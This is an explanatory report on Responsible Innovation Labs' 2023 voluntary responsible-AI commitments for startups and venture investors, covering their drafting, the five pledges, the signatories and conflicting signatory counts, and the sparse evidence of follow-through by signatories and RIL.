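# Who signed Responsible Innovation Labs' Responsible AI Commitments, and what followed

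## What the commitments ask and what a signature means

The Voluntary Responsible AI Commitments for Startups and Investors are five general pledges about how technology startups should build and use AI. Responsible Innovation Labs (RIL), a US nonprofit that brings together investors and technology executives, published them on 14 November 2023 with a 15-page how-to guide, the Responsible AI Protocol. Thirty-five investment firms signed at the start and other organisations followed, though exactly what they agreed to by signing is less clear than the title suggests.

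### Investors, startups and RIL

A venture firm invests other people's money in young companies, which make up its portfolio, in return for shares. The money comes from limited partners, mostly institutions such as pension funds and university endowments. Before investing, the firm checks the company, a process called due diligence. Founders who need money therefore have a reason to care what investors ask about, and RIL based its plan on that. In Stanford eCorner's *Toward a Future of Responsible Innovation* (2021), Jon Zieger, RIL's first executive director, said that venture and private equity firms could steer companies if they adopted ethical standards as criteria for investing.

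Zieger founded RIL with Hemant Taneja of the venture firm General Catalyst and Diede van Lamoen, according to a press release (Responsible Innovation Labs, 2022). Zieger and van Lamoen had both worked at the payments company Stripe, an early General Catalyst investment, Zieger as general counsel and van Lamoen as head of international business. In General Catalyst's *An Open Invitation to Embrace Responsible Innovation* (2021), written in the week of RIL's public launch, Taneja argued that regulators have neither the technical understanding nor the access to oversee modern software companies, so the people who fund those companies must think about consequences early. He also argued that only companies that serve society's long-term interests get to compound their returns over decades, so the ethical choice is also the profitable one. This belief is convenient for an investor, and it runs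 through everything RIL later wrote about AI.

RIL was a small organization that spent about $832,000 in 2023 and got nearly all its income from donations, according to ProPublica's *Responsible Innovation Labs Inc*, a page of figures from RIL's tax returns. RIL did not pay Taneja.

The White House's AI pledges of 2023 did not cover startups that built products on other companies' models. In July seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made the promises in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. Eight more, including Cohere, Nvidia and Palantir, followed in a second round, according to RTTNews' *8 more companies commit to manage AI risks*. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), concerns generative foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which other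 firms build products. It did not cover, for example, a ten-person company selling a hiring tool built on someone else's model. InvestmentNews' *Top VC firms pledge responsible strategy on AI startups* (2023) reported that the compulsory tests in President Biden's October 2023 executive order applied only to makers of the most powerful models, so they did not cover that company's tool either.

RIL focused on small companies because large developers employ specialists in AI safety and early-stage companies do not, its adviser Lauren Wagner told the Fortune reporter Paolo Confino (2023), in *Commerce Department and VC firms partner to encourage “responsible” AI use*. A person close to the effort told Confino that the focus was also meant to keep rules from favouring the biggest companies. Some investors hoped to head off top-down regulation that might hold back innovation and their returns,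 according to Axios' *VC firms working with D.C. to "self-regulate" AI startup investing*. None of this shows bad faith, but it does mean that a signature alone is not enough to tell whether a firm was concerned about AI or about regulation from Washington.

### How the text came about

A core working group of twenty people met weekly through the summer of 2023. Responsible Innovation Labs' *Overview*, a mid-2023 note, lists all the members. Three, including Taneja, worked at General Catalyst and three more for RIL. The rest included Meta's chief ethicist Chloé Bakalar, the Anthropic policy analyst Liane Lovitt, Paula Goldman of Salesforce, Dan Huttenlocher of MIT, the heads of several AI startups, and two former federal officials, Aneesh Chopra and Michelle Lee. Nobody on the list came from an advocacy group. RIL put civil society in a "broader coalition" whose input the core group would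 weigh.

The group settled early on five parts close to the final ones, though "Auditing & Evidence of Trustworthiness" later became a pledge to audit and test for product safety. At that stage, RIL described the protocol as both a decision guide and an "accountability mechanism". Confino still described some accountability on 3 October, reporting that signatories agreed to disclose safety evaluations, submit to regular audits and carry out any improvements. Axios had earlier reported much softer terms, under which investors would *consider* certain commitments and *encourage* their companies to do the same. The accounts from November match the softer version, and none mentions a duty to allow outside audits.

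The Commerce Department commented on the text of the commitments and supported them, but nothing in its statement makes it an author or a party to whom signatories owed anything. A senior official told Axios that Commerce had "provided feedback" to RIL about the department's priorities, and that voluntary commitments could "serve as a bridge to regulation". Gaurab Bansal, who had become RIL's executive director that September, said RIL spoke with administration officials a number of times before publishing, as Axios reported at the launch. Confino described a larger role for the department than it did, calling the initiative a joint effort between the department and RIL and writing that the government was entering into an agreement with venture firms.

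Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, a former venture capitalist, appeared with RIL in San Francisco on 14 November. She spoke briefly to reporters without taking questions, then joined investors and founders for a closed discussion. According to Government Technology's *Tech Leaders Release AI Safety Principles With Federal Backing*, Raimondo said that pledges from "the biggest AI companies" were not enough and that the whole ecosystem had to make them.

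### The five commitments

The original text was not found on RIL's website, so this section relies on other sources. *Responsible Innovation Lab*, an item in the Ben's Bites newsletter, gives the headings. Jama Adams summarised the substance on RIL's behalf in *A better way to build*, a later proposal for a conference session. *5 Steps Your Business Needs to Take to Build Responsible AI*, Ben Sherry's article for the business magazine Inc., gives the fullest account of the protocol's advice, with commentary from Bansal.

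Under the first commitment, "Secure organizational buy-in on responsible AI," a company should set up internal governance, meaning a settled way to decide how it will use AI and who answers for the risks. RIL suggests a stakeholder forum, a recurring meeting with people from every part of the business. Bansal's reason was that risk grows when departments work separately, and that a divided company reacts slowly in a crisis. For a five-person startup, the forum may be just a standing item at the weekly meeting.

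Under "Foster trust through transparency", a company commits to documenting how it builds and adopts its AI systems, putting users' privacy and safety first, and disclosing "appropriate" information. The word "appropriate" appears to let each company decide how much to disclose. RIL advises founders to consider publishing a statement of values that covers what they plan to do with AI, what could go wrong and what they are doing about it. It also suggests a model card, a short public document on a model's uses and safety evaluations, for each new model version they release.

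Under the third heading, "Forecast AI risks & benefits", the company writes down the limits of a planned system and the harms it might do, and uses this assessment in design. Sherry says the assessment should cover the model's reliability, security and vulnerabilities, any bias, the data behind it, and its fit with the company's values. Bansal argued that stock-market investors and regulators would want the same information later, so it is cheaper to collect it early.

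"Audit and test to ensure product safety" is the most concrete of the five commitments. Adams describes checking a system's output, including for bias and discrimination, and keeping a written record of the results. The company should also do adversarial testing, or red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the system misbehave. According to Sherry, the protocol also suggests monitoring for errors, publishing key information about the models, keeping a human involved when AI helps make decisions, and restricting uses outside the stated purpose. Bansal spoke of "a baseline of responsibility" that a company should meet before releasing anything to customers. These accounts don't define that baseline, so a startup that ran a few tests in an afternoon and one that spent a month testing could both say they had tested.

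Under the last commitment, "Make regular and ongoing improvements", the company collects feedback, repeats its forecasts as its use of AI changes, keeps testing, and tells its stakeholders what it has changed. This makes the other four commitments ongoing too, though here again the accounts don't specify how often the company should repeat the work.

### What a signer promises

All five commitments describe what a company does to its own product. Most venture firms have no AI product, so their signatures have to mean something else. Sherry explains this most clearly, saying that the investment firms committed to encourage their portfolio companies to adopt the protocol and to take it into account in due diligence on potential investments. The first Axios report describes the same two duties. Other coverage is less precise. Government Technology described the signers, most of them investors,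 as "committing to five broad-strokes principles", without distinguishing what investors promised from what software companies promised.

A startup that signs the commitments promises to govern, document, forecast, test and improve. An investor that signs them promises to consider these practices before investing and to urge its companies to adopt them afterwards. It does not promise that its companies will adopt any of them, or that it will turn down companies that refuse.

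Weighing risks can still be serious work. In a 2024 client alert, *AI Venture Coalition Commitments Encourage Responsible AI Development*, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler predicted that signatory investors would look for clear forecasts of risk, detailed testing protocols, and evidence of governance and red teaming. The firm was advising clients, and the commitments themselves don't seem to prescribe any such list. One signatory, the Canadian firm Radical Ventures, published its own method. In *Underwriting Responsible AI*, Leah Morris and Rosenberg described a register in which the investor scores each possible harm by likelihood and severity and considers what it would cost to reduce. The scores guide an investment committee's discussion but do not settle the outcome. They wrote that venture capital exists to take selected risks, and that a firm may look at a bad score, budget for the repair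 and invest.

Signers described the pledge in different ways. In Venture Daily's *Top VC Firms Unite to Create Protocol*, Ganesh Bell of Insight Partners said, "This is not regulation," and saw the pledge as a way for firms to share good practice. In the same piece, Shahin Farshchi of Lux Capital expected the collaboration to eventually produce regulation. Bansal's stated aim, to bring about "a mindset of responsibility", was vaguer than either.

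Four relations to RIL are easily confused, and only one of them is a signature. RIL had *members* well before it had AI commitments. In June 2022 it published a general charter on responsible innovation, and General Catalyst (2022) listed forty organisations joining under it, including technology companies, venture firms and limited partners such as Princeton's investment company. Joining under the charter was not signing the AI commitments, which appeared seventeen months later and which each organisation would have had to sign separately. In the tax-return text on Impala's *Responsible Innovation Labs Inc*, RIL counted as a member anyone who had joined in support of the charter "or one or more of our commitments". It gave the total as nearly 100 while it was still preparing to launch the AI standards, so that figure is not a count of their signatories.

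The *drafters* were the people in the working group. Lovitt's seat on it did not make Anthropic a signatory, nor did Bakalar's make Meta one. *Endorsers* are harder to identify because RIL used "endorsed" in two senses. Its mid-2023 overview says that OpenAI and Anthropic had "endorsed this effort" and were contributing to the protocol. This is RIL's account of support for a project whose text was unfinished, not evidence that either company later signed. RIL afterwards used the same verb for signing. Its tax return for 2023, reproduced in Cause IQ's *Program areas at Responsible Innovation Labs*, says that more than 100 organisations "endorsed" the framework. Funding RIL was also different from signing. The $400,000 grant listed on the MacArthur Foundation's *Responsible Innovation Labs* page was for general operating costs and implied no promise about AI by the foundation.

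### A fund whose company skips the tests

Suppose a fund signs the commitments and then buys 10 per cent of a startup that has not signed them. The startup sells employers software that screens job applicants, without ever testing it for bias or anything else. Has anyone broken a promise?

The startup has not broken any commitments, because it made none and its investor's signature does not bind it. If it had also signed, it would have broken the fourth commitment. Whether the fund broke its commitments depends on what its partners did. If they asked about testing before they invested, heard that there was none, and invested anyway because sales were growing, they still took the matter into account. If they later urged the founders to start testing and the founders declined, they gave encouragement. The fund would then have kept both its promises, even though the untested product is on the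 market. It broke its word only if nobody there asked about testing or raised it afterwards, and an outsider cannot tell from the product which of these happened.

An investor that always asks but never lets the answer affect its decisions does not seem to be taking anything into account. But showing this would take a pattern across many deals, including the ones the firm turned down, and venture firms rarely publish those.

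The usual defence of such a light promise is that venture firms seldom control the companies they invest in. Axios made this point at the time, adding that several investors together may hold a majority. In the example, three more signatories with 15 per cent each would bring the group to 55 per cent, enough to win an ordinary shareholder vote, though none of them would have promised to use their votes that way.

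I think the defence is good for the period after the investment and much weaker for the period before it.

A firm that hasn't yet bought shares in a company has no control over it, but it can make testing a condition of the deal because the founders want its money. Another investor pledge, Paladin Capital Group's *Investment Principles and Commitments on Trust, Safety, and Security*, uses stronger wording than RIL's. It calls on investors to consider its principles when they invest and then "insist" on monitoring, whereas RIL's signatories undertook to weigh and encourage.

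Limited partners could also put pressure on venture firms, which depend on them for money as startups depend on venture firms. The PRI, a UN-backed investor network, calls client demand one of the main drivers of responsible investment in venture capital. A university endowment, for example, could ask a signatory fund what it had asked the hiring startup and how the fund used the answer.

Human rights groups set a higher standard than RIL did. Amnesty International's *Silicon Shadows* (2023), written with the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, bases its standard for venture firms on the United Nations' guiding principles on business: investors must take "proactive and ongoing steps" to identify the harms they may be involved in and respond to them. A fund that asked about testing only once and accepted the answer would keep its promise to RIL but fall short of this standard.

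## Who signed at launch, and how many signed later

At least 50 organizations had signed the commitments by the day RIL published them, but only 21 have been identified. Taneja named those 21 when he announced the launch and made clear that there were others. Some list of signatories was circulating at the time, because the payments news site PYMNTS (2023) quoted a crypto-industry chief executive who called it a "very helpful list to not accept money from". That executive may have seen only Taneja's 21 names.

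### The 21 names

Seventeen of the 21 are investors. Ten are venture firms that put much of their money into young companies: Antler, Bain Capital Ventures, Base10 Partners, Felicis, General Catalyst, Lux Capital, Mayfield, Radical Ventures, Ribbit Capital and XYZ Venture Capital. Antler invests earliest, often before the founders have a product. Radical is the largest venture fund that invests only in AI, according to Morris and Rosenberg, who worked there. "Early-stage" is a loose label for this group, since firms such as General Catalyst also invest in large and mature companies.

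Seven more are growth or corporate investors. General Atlantic, Generation Investment Management, Insight Partners, IVP, the Swedish investment company Kinnevik and SoftBank Investment Advisers mostly back companies that already have customers. Intel Capital invests for the chipmaker Intel. RIL wrote the commitments for companies that are just starting. A growth investor may ask about bias testing after a product has been on sale for years, when it can still request fixes but can no longer delay the release.

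Three of the signatories are AI companies. Inflection AI, which built its own language models and a chatbot called Pi, had already made the White House pledges in July, and it is the only organization known to have signed both documents. Credo AI sells software for governing AI systems, and Arthur sells software for monitoring and testing them. Both would gain customers if thousands of startups began to govern and test their AI, so they had little to lose by signing. They also helped write the text. Responsible Innovation Labs listed Credo AI's founder, Navrina Singh, and Arthur's chief scientist, John Dickerson, in the working group, along with staff of General Catalyst and Generation. The chief executives of Grammarly, Hive and Hippocratic AI were also in the group, but their companies are not among the 21. They may be among the signatories Taneja left out.

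The last name is the Ford Foundation, a philanthropy that also gave RIL money. It is neither a startup with an AI product nor a venture firm, the two roles the commitments describe. It does invest a large endowment, so it may have signed as a kind of limited partner, but no explanation from the foundation has turned up.

For twelve of the 21, including the Ford Foundation, SoftBank and all three AI companies, Taneja's word appears to be the only evidence that they signed. The rest have some further support. Partners at Lux, IVP and Insight explained their firms' pledges to Venture Daily, and Radical stated in writing that it had signed. Mayfield's managing partner, Navin Chaddha, appeared on a panel with RIL's chief operating officer two weeks after the launch, according to slides from the chip-startup incubator Silicon Catalyst (2023). There is still little reason to doubt the other twelve,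 because it would have been foolish for an investor to claim falsely in public that SoftBank or the Ford Foundation had signed.

Most of the 21 were new to RIL. Only Base10, General Catalyst, Generation, Kinnevik and Lux were on the full list of charter members that General Catalyst published in June 2022. Ford had joined by August 2023, when the conservative-run website InfluenceWatch copied a longer list of 56. The other 50 members on that list are not known to have signed the AI commitments, though some may have done so without appearing in Taneja's announcement.

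### Signing before the text was final

Five firms had signed well before the launch. Axios named Bain Capital Ventures, General Catalyst, Lux, Mayfield and IVP on 27 September 2023 and reported that dozens were said to have signed. Six days later Confino listed the same five in Fortune, "with others that requested to not be named". An RIL spokesperson confirmed this.

Confino was describing signatories who wanted to stay anonymous, though the wording could be misread as describing firms that had agreed to something less than signing. It is unknown whether they had changed their minds by November, or whether RIL included them in its launch figures. Bansal told Bloomberg, in the article that InvestmentNews carried, that founders would be watching the signatories to make sure they followed through. Secret signatures fit badly with how RIL expected the commitments to work, because founders can't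 watch a firm if they don't know it signed.

It is also unclear what the early firms signed. RIL had planned to circulate the protocol in September for feedback as well as endorsement, and Axios was still describing the framework as a work in progress. In October Confino wrote of disclosing safety evaluations and submitting to regular audits, while the launch-day reports referred more loosely to transparency, auditing and testing. The September signatures therefore probably show support for a draft. None of the coverage makes clear whether the firms had to sign again once RIL had settled the text.

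### Reconciling the counts

Published signatory totals range from 35 to more than 100, and much of the difference comes from who is counted. On launch day, Axios' *Commerce boosts new effort on responsible AI for startups* (2023) reported 35 investors, while Government Technology reported 35 "companies and investor groups".

| Date | Count | Who is in it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 September 2023 | "Dozens" | Firms; the five named are all investors | Axios |
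| 14 November 2023 | 35 | Investors | Axios, InvestmentNews |
| 14 November 2023 | 35 | Companies and investor groups | Government Technology |
| 14 November 2023 | 35+ and 15+ | Venture firms, and companies separately | Taneja |
| 15 November 2023 | More than 40 | Venture firms | Venture Daily |
| Mid-November 2023 | Over 40 | Venture firms | PYMNTS |
| 15 February 2024 | Over 100 | Venture funds "and others" in technology | Lowenstein Sandler |
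| RIL's tax return for 2023 | 100+ | Organizations, including more than 50 venture firms | Cause IQ |

The count of 35 at launch almost certainly includes only investors. Taneja counted the companies separately, and all six signatories that Government Technology named are investors. Taneja must have counted the Ford Foundation in one of the two groups, presumably with the companies.

The press figure of 40 is harder to explain. A few more firms may have signed within a day of the launch, or writers may have added some of the companies to the 35. PYMNTS gave both "over 40" and "over three-dozen" for the same firms in the same article, so the figure is weak evidence of how many signed.

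The total number of signatories roughly doubled in three months, from at least 50 at launch, counting both of Taneja's groups, to 100. Venture firms went from about 35 to a little over 50, an increase of around 40 per cent, while other signatories went from about 15 to nearly 50. The launch figure of 35 covers only investors, so comparing it with the later total of 100 makes it look as if the number of signatories nearly tripled.

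These sums are rough because every figure in them is a minimum. If the press was right that 40 venture firms had signed by November, the increase in venture firms shrinks to about ten. The increase would be larger if RIL's tax return left out growth investors such as General Atlantic, which Taneja had counted as venture firms. In each case, most of the growth came from organizations other than venture firms. Many of them were presumably startups, which make the more demanding promise.

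All the growth on record came in the first three months. Lowenstein Sandler put the total above 100 by mid-February 2024, and Adams still gave "100+ signatories" in the later conference proposal. Some more may have signed in between, but an organization with 150 signatories would probably have said so. No count or new signatory from 2025 or 2026 has turned up. The Startups and Society Initiative, which merged into RIL in 2025, described its work then as coaching, frameworks and community, and didn't mention signatures.

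The "more than 50 companies" on the MacArthur Foundation's grant page seem to be RIL's charter members, not the "more than 50" venture firms in the tax return, because the foundation uses the charter's language to describe what the companies agreed to.

The 56 charter members of August 2023 and the 50 signatories at launch also add up to exactly 100 if the six organizations known to be on both lists are counted once. This may be a coincidence, but RIL had mixed the two groups before. Its earlier return, on Impala, listed Bain Capital Ventures, Mayfield and IVP among its members, though none of the three was on the charter list that InfluenceWatch copied. RIL probably counted them because they had signed the AI commitments.

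If RIL did the same thing again in the later return, the total of 100 would show hardly any growth. But RIL wrote there that more than 100 organizations had endorsed the AI framework itself, so it is more likely that the number of signatures doubled. Only the full list could settle it.

### Were the companies already in the investors' portfolios?

A startup that signs on its own initiative is better evidence of interest in the commitments than one whose main shareholder asked it to sign. This distinction is relevant to RIL because General Catalyst described at least four of the forty members that joined in 2022 (Cityblock Health, Guild Education, Transcarent and Warby Parker) as partners or as businesses it had helped to create.

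It is unclear whether any of the 17 investors that signed owned shares in the three AI companies in November 2023. Mozilla Ventures' *At the India AI Impact Summit 2026* presents Credo AI as a portfolio company, but Mozilla Ventures is not among the known signatories, and a 2026 portfolio does not establish who owned shares in 2023. Arthur's documented connection to General Catalyst is that people from both sat in the working group, which does not show ownership. Inflection has no documented connection to any of the 17 investors beyond signing the same commitments.

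Nobody outside RIL can check whether the other companies are in signatories' portfolios, because their names are not public. These companies include at least a dozen that signed at launch and most of those that signed in the following months. If many of them are in those portfolios, the total would look more like a few investors' networks than a broad movement. That would also count in the investors' favour, since half of what they had promised was to urge their companies to adopt the protocol.

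### Hundreds of billions of dollars

Taneja said the launch signatories represented "hundreds of billions in capital". The figure is plausible for a group that includes SoftBank, General Atlantic and Insight, but it is a poor measure of how many startups the commitments reached.

Large sums tend to be invested in a small number of large companies. If two funds sign, one with $10 billion in 50 mature companies and the other with $100 million in 200 new ones, the first brings 99 per cent of the capital but only a fifth of the companies. Without the first fund, the headline figure would fall to $100 million, but 200 of the 250 companies would still have an investor that signed.

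Much of the money had also already been invested by November 2023. The promise to consider responsible AI in due diligence applies to new deals, so only the promise of encouragement covers companies already in the portfolio. A lot of that money had gone into businesses that were not building AI.

Even a count of portfolio companies could include the same startup more than once, because startups usually have several investors. One funded by Lux, Felicis and General Catalyst would appear three times if each firm reported its own total. Reports also differ on whether the signatory was Bain Capital or Bain Capital Ventures, the venture arm of that much larger investment firm. Taneja named the venture arm. Including the parent's assets would greatly inflate the signatories' combined assets without adding any startups.

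RIL's tax return also includes a figure of more than $500 billion. This is the money managed by the limited partners that RIL brought together at its events, and it is unrelated to the signatures.

Press estimates of how many startups the commitments could reach were more cautious than the capital figure. The Bloomberg article referred to "potentially thousands of startups", and Axios wrote in September that RIL had designed the effort to cover thousands of "current and future" ones. Both describe companies that signatories might influence. It would be useful to know how many distinct AI startups signatories had funded since November 2023, and how many of those had heard of the protocol. RIL does not appear to have published either number.

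## Whether signatories acted and reported on it

There is little public evidence of what signatories did after signing, and the commitments don't appear to have required them to provide any. RIL counted signatures and organized events, and by 2025 it had moved on to other work. Amnesty International's review of venture firms covers two known signatories, but it appeared a month after the launch, too early to show whether the pledge had changed anything.

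### Signing, policy, practice and reporting

A venture firm that signs the commitments may or may not also adopt an AI policy, change how it invests, and publish what it has done. Each of these steps needs its own evidence, though people often treat the signature as evidence of them all.

A firm's name on a list of signatories, or its own statement, shows that it signed. A written procedure, such as a due diligence questionnaire that covers whether a startup has tested its product for bias, shows that the firm has a policy. Crediting RIL with that policy would require the document to refer to the commitments or at least date from after the firm signed.

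It is hardest to show that a firm changed its practice. An outsider would have to compare deals from before and after the firm signed, to see whether partners asked new questions and whether the answers ever changed the terms. For companies already in the portfolio, the evidence would be a startup that began testing because the firm urged it to. To report on its practice, the firm would have to publish some of this information, such as how many AI startups it considered in a year and how many it asked about testing.

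Radical Ventures' register of possible harms is good evidence of a policy but weaker evidence of practice, because a published method does not show how often a bad score stopped an investment or changed its terms. The only named example found among startups is Humanitas. Adams wrote that it had implemented resources from RIL's framework, which is a claim about practice, but RIL made it on the company's behalf.

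### No duty to report

The part of the investor pledge that Amnesty International quoted is weaker than most press accounts suggested. Investors pledged to "make reasonable efforts" to consult the commitments in due diligence, encourage the companies they fund to sign, and foster responsible AI practices among those companies. They also agreed to follow responsible practices when building or adopting AI themselves. None of these promises requires a firm to tell RIL or the public what it did, and none has a deadline or target.

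Lawyers use "reasonable efforts" for a promise to try rather than to succeed. In a contract dispute, a court can decide whether a party tried hard enough. The commitments were not binding, so each firm could judge its own efforts.

If investors kept their promise to encourage companies to sign, some of those companies should be among the public signatories. By RIL's count, a little over 50 venture firms and nearly 50 other organizations had signed by early 2024. Even if investors had recruited all of the other organizations, that would be about one per venture firm, and a large firm owns shares in dozens of companies. Investors may have encouraged few companies, most of those they encouraged may have declined, or companies may have adopted the practices without signing. The counts aren't enough to tell which, because they are minimums and cover only the first few months.

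Startups that signed did promise some disclosure, but the wording was loose enough that a startup could keep its promise by briefing its board.

In October 2023, Confino described audits of signatories' "AI platforms". Most venture firms have no such platforms, so the audits would have revealed more about startups than about investors. An auditor might have found that a startup never tested its hiring tool, but not whether the startup's investors had asked about testing. By launch day, Bloomberg was calling the guidelines "open-ended". RIL may have dropped the audits by then, but Confino more likely overstated them, given that Axios had earlier reported softer terms.

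### Founders and investors as enforcers

According to Bloomberg's launch article, carried by InvestmentNews, enforcement was up to the venture firms and startups themselves. Bansal expected investors and founders to scrutinize each other.

Founders have little reason to report investors who don't keep their commitments. Suppose a founder pitches an AI product to four signatories. Three ask how she tested it, and the fourth asks only about sales. She now has evidence about the fourth firm that no outsider has, but that firm has saved her work and may offer her money sooner. If she complained that it was too easy on her, she would probably lose the investment. A founder who had already spent heavily on testing would mind the omission more, because she would want investors to value that testing. She would still find it simpler to take money from one of the other three than to report the fourth,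 and RIL doesn't seem to have described a way to report it.

Investors are better placed to check on founders. They often sit on a company's board and receive regular reports, so they can find out whether it tests its products. But publicizing the company's failures would reduce the value of their own shares, so they would raise problems in private. That may work well, but it doesn't show the public which signatories have acted on the commitments.

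RIL could have collected the information itself by sending a short yearly questionnaire to about 100 signatories, though some might have overstated what they had done. It employed only a handful of people, so it could not have audited every deal. If 50 firms each considered 40 AI startups a year, there would be 2,000 decisions to examine.

RIL was not well placed to criticize signatories, though. Its board consisted of its three founders, one of whom, Taneja, ran General Catalyst, and RIL took money from the Ford Foundation, another signatory. In its tax return for 2023, RIL described expanding the board and strengthening its oversight as opportunities for the future. Its return for 2024 still listed three board members.

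### What RIL told the tax authorities

US nonprofits describe their programs each year in a public tax return, Form 990. RIL's descriptions for 2022, 2023 and 2024 give the commitments less and less importance.

RIL wrote the 2022 description while preparing for the launch in the last quarter of 2023. It said it was "focused on implementation" of the AI commitments, which it had yet to publish. The filed text, which the data site Intellispect reproduces, still contains a reminder to "add links".

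The 2023 return, which the nonprofit data site Siviq reproduces, is the most informative. RIL wrote that the framework had led to an "ongoing community of practice" among venture firms that rarely learned together. Such a group, in which people in the same line of work compare methods, could have changed how some firms invest, but RIL did not say how many firms took part or describe anything they had changed as a result. It did report positive reviews of its activities in general.

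RIL then admitted that it needed to "improve the metrics to determine our impact beyond the inputs". Its examples of inputs were the number of people at its events, the number of signatories and the money that participants managed, which were also the main figures in its publicity. RIL was right to call them inputs, because 100 signatures can lead to a great deal of testing or to none. The admission is also good evidence that, when it wrote the return, RIL had no systematic record of what signatories were doing, since it would have had every reason to mention one.

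RIL did not mention the better measures, the AI commitments, the signatories or venture firms in its program description for 2024, also on Siviq. It wrote instead about training and research for technology entrepreneurs, and about a "consortium" that brought people together from across the technology industry. Nonprofits don't have to list everything they do in a short description, so some work with investors may have continued, but RIL evidently no longer wanted to emphasize it.

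### More money and a different plan

Lack of money does not explain the change. RIL's income rose sevenfold between 2022 and 2024, as its returns show.

| Year | Revenue | Spending | Net assets at year end | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $353,253 | $620,151 | $57,946 | 5 |
| 2023 | $981,435 | $832,493 | $206,888 | 6 |
| 2024 | $2,490,600 | $1,136,191 | $1,561,297 | 4 |

RIL was short of money at the launch in November 2023. It postponed that week's annual summit to 2024, partly to build up a reserve. A year later it had enough to cover about sixteen months at its 2024 rate of spending. It had fewer employees by then, but its spending on outside help for its programs had risen from $166,000 in 2023 to about $419,000, some of which could have paid for a survey of signatories.

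The money came from foundations and other donors, and RIL reported no membership dues. The MacArthur Foundation's grant covered two years from 2023. In 2024 the funders included Melinda French Gates's Pivotal Philanthropies Foundation, the Ford Foundation and the Taneja Family Foundation, according to Impala, and the largest single grant exceeded $1 million. The Ford Foundation's grant page, *General support to advance responsible innovation and a more rigorous approach*, lists another $500,000 for March 2025 to December 2026. Like MacArthur's, this grant was for general support, so RIL could have spent it on following up the commitments or on something else.

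In its 2023 return, RIL wrote that it needed a clearer business model before it could seek regular income from industry. An organization that hopes to sell services to investors and startups has a reason to avoid embarrassing them. There is no direct evidence that this influenced its decisions about the commitments.

RIL's newsletter suggests that its attention moved away from the commitments soon after the launch. The archive page, Responsible Innovation Labs' *Artificial Intelligence*, lists eleven weekly issues, from the week of the launch to 14 March 2024. Only the launch issue mentions the commitments in its summary. The others cover subjects such as the EU's AI Act, computer chips and deepfakes. RIL may have continued the weekly news elsewhere, but the next item on the page is a Labor Day essay, apparently from 2025.

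Responsible Innovation Labs' practical guides also moved away from investors. Its *Resources* page lists an elections playbook for startups from April 2024, advice on the US election results from December 2024, and a later piece for founders called "Growth, for Good". The page lists no report on how signatories carried out the commitments. However, it is incomplete, since it omits the AI protocol, and individual signatories could have published their own reports.

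By 2025 RIL was concentrating on founders. When the Startups and Society Initiative joined RIL that year, it invited its followers to EDGES, a September summit for people building startups. RIL's event page, *EDGES by RIL*, advertised an invitation-only gathering in San Francisco with "lightweight frameworks" for difficult decisions. The program covered AI policy and risk, and the speakers included the general counsel of Hippocratic AI, whose chief executive had helped draft the commitments. The commitments were not among the advertised topics.

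In 2023 RIL had relied on pressure from investors to improve startups. At EDGES it instead tried to persuade and train founders directly, which may be more effective, since founders decide how to build the product. This approach does not depend on investors keeping their promises, so RIL would have had less reason to find out whether they had.

RIL still existed in 2026, at least legally. Impala listed it as tax-exempt, but that is weak evidence of activity, because a US nonprofit loses its exemption automatically only after three years without filing a return. Ford's grant runs to the end of 2026. No RIL event or publication dated 2026 has turned up.

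### Amnesty's review of twelve investors

Amnesty International and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reviewed the ten largest venture firms that had invested in generative AI and two accelerators, which give very young startups money and training. Researchers read the firms' websites and wrote to all twelve in May 2023, then again on 9 November with their findings. None of the firms replied.

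The researchers scored twelve firms on eight questions about their public commitments, policies, due diligence and support for portfolio companies, with up to two points per question. The two firms known to have signed RIL's commitments did much better than most of the others. Insight Partners scored 8 out of 16 and General Catalyst 6, while nine of the other ten scored zero. The accelerator Techstars, which is not known to have signed, scored highest, with 12.

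Some of that advantage came from the signature. Each firm received a point under "policy" for signing, and General Catalyst received another for working with RIL to support its companies, though it gave no details of the support. Without those points, Insight would have 7 and General Catalyst 4. One of General Catalyst's remaining points was for considering responsible technology when it invests, although, according to the explanation beside the score, the firm had not disclosed whether it did so. The other three were for general statements of principle on its website.

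More evidence supports Insight's score, but most of it predates the pledge. The firm adopted a policy on environmental, social and governance (ESG) risks in 2015. An outside adviser, Malk Partners, checked every new investment for those risks, and Insight's staff followed up with the company's managers for as long as the firm held its shares. The checks covered data privacy in some detail. Insight could have kept its promise to RIL by adding a few questions about AI to this process. Ganesh Bell of Insight told Bloomberg that the commitments would bring an "additional level of hygiene" to managing investments, which suggests that he expected some change, but he did not say what the firm would add.

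The review is therefore useful mainly as a baseline. It suggests that firms already interested in responsible investment were more likely to sign, but it doesn't show that signing made them more responsible. It also measured what firms published, and the researchers acknowledged that some might have practices they did not disclose. Amnesty International's press summary, *Venture capital firms funding generative artificial intelligence ignoring duty*, went further and accused leading firms of having "refused" to carry out basic human rights checks, although unanswered letters and sparse websites don't show that firms refused.

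The case of Bessemer Venture Partners shows that a firm could join RIL without leaving any sign of it that a researcher would find on the firm's website. RIL named Bessemer in its 2022 tax return among the investors that had joined it, yet Amnesty's researchers found nothing relevant to any of their eight questions. Bessemer is not known to have signed the AI commitments, so it broke no known promise to RIL about AI.

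A fair test would repeat the scorecard a few years later, give no points for signing, and compare signatories with firms that started from similar scores. This would be much easier if venture firms regularly published reports on their human rights checks and the companies they fund reported annually, as Amnesty recommends.

### Later work on venture investors

In February 2024, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler thought that RIL's commitments and similar efforts might end up "fundamentally shaping" the AI industry's norms. A project that began in 2025 suggests that the norms for investors were still unsettled more than a year later.

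The Project Liberty Institute started the project with two networks of venture investors: ImpactVC, which has more than 700 members, and VentureESG, since renamed Reframe Venture. The partners announced it at SuperVenture 2025, a conference for venture firms and limited partners. They said the industry was under growing pressure to define responsible investment in data and AI, and planned to begin by surveying current practice across the sector.

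Project Liberty Institute's *Venture Capital Tools for Responsible and Impactful Investment in AI* later introduced a toolkit for investors. The partners behind it said that limited partners and venture firms in every market were telling them AI was moving faster than "existing diligence and governance practices". If RIL's protocol had become standard among venture firms, there would have been less demand for another toolkit. But the partners had an interest in finding a gap that their own work could fill, and a toolkit for investors worldwide may meet needs that a 15-page American guide for startups did not.

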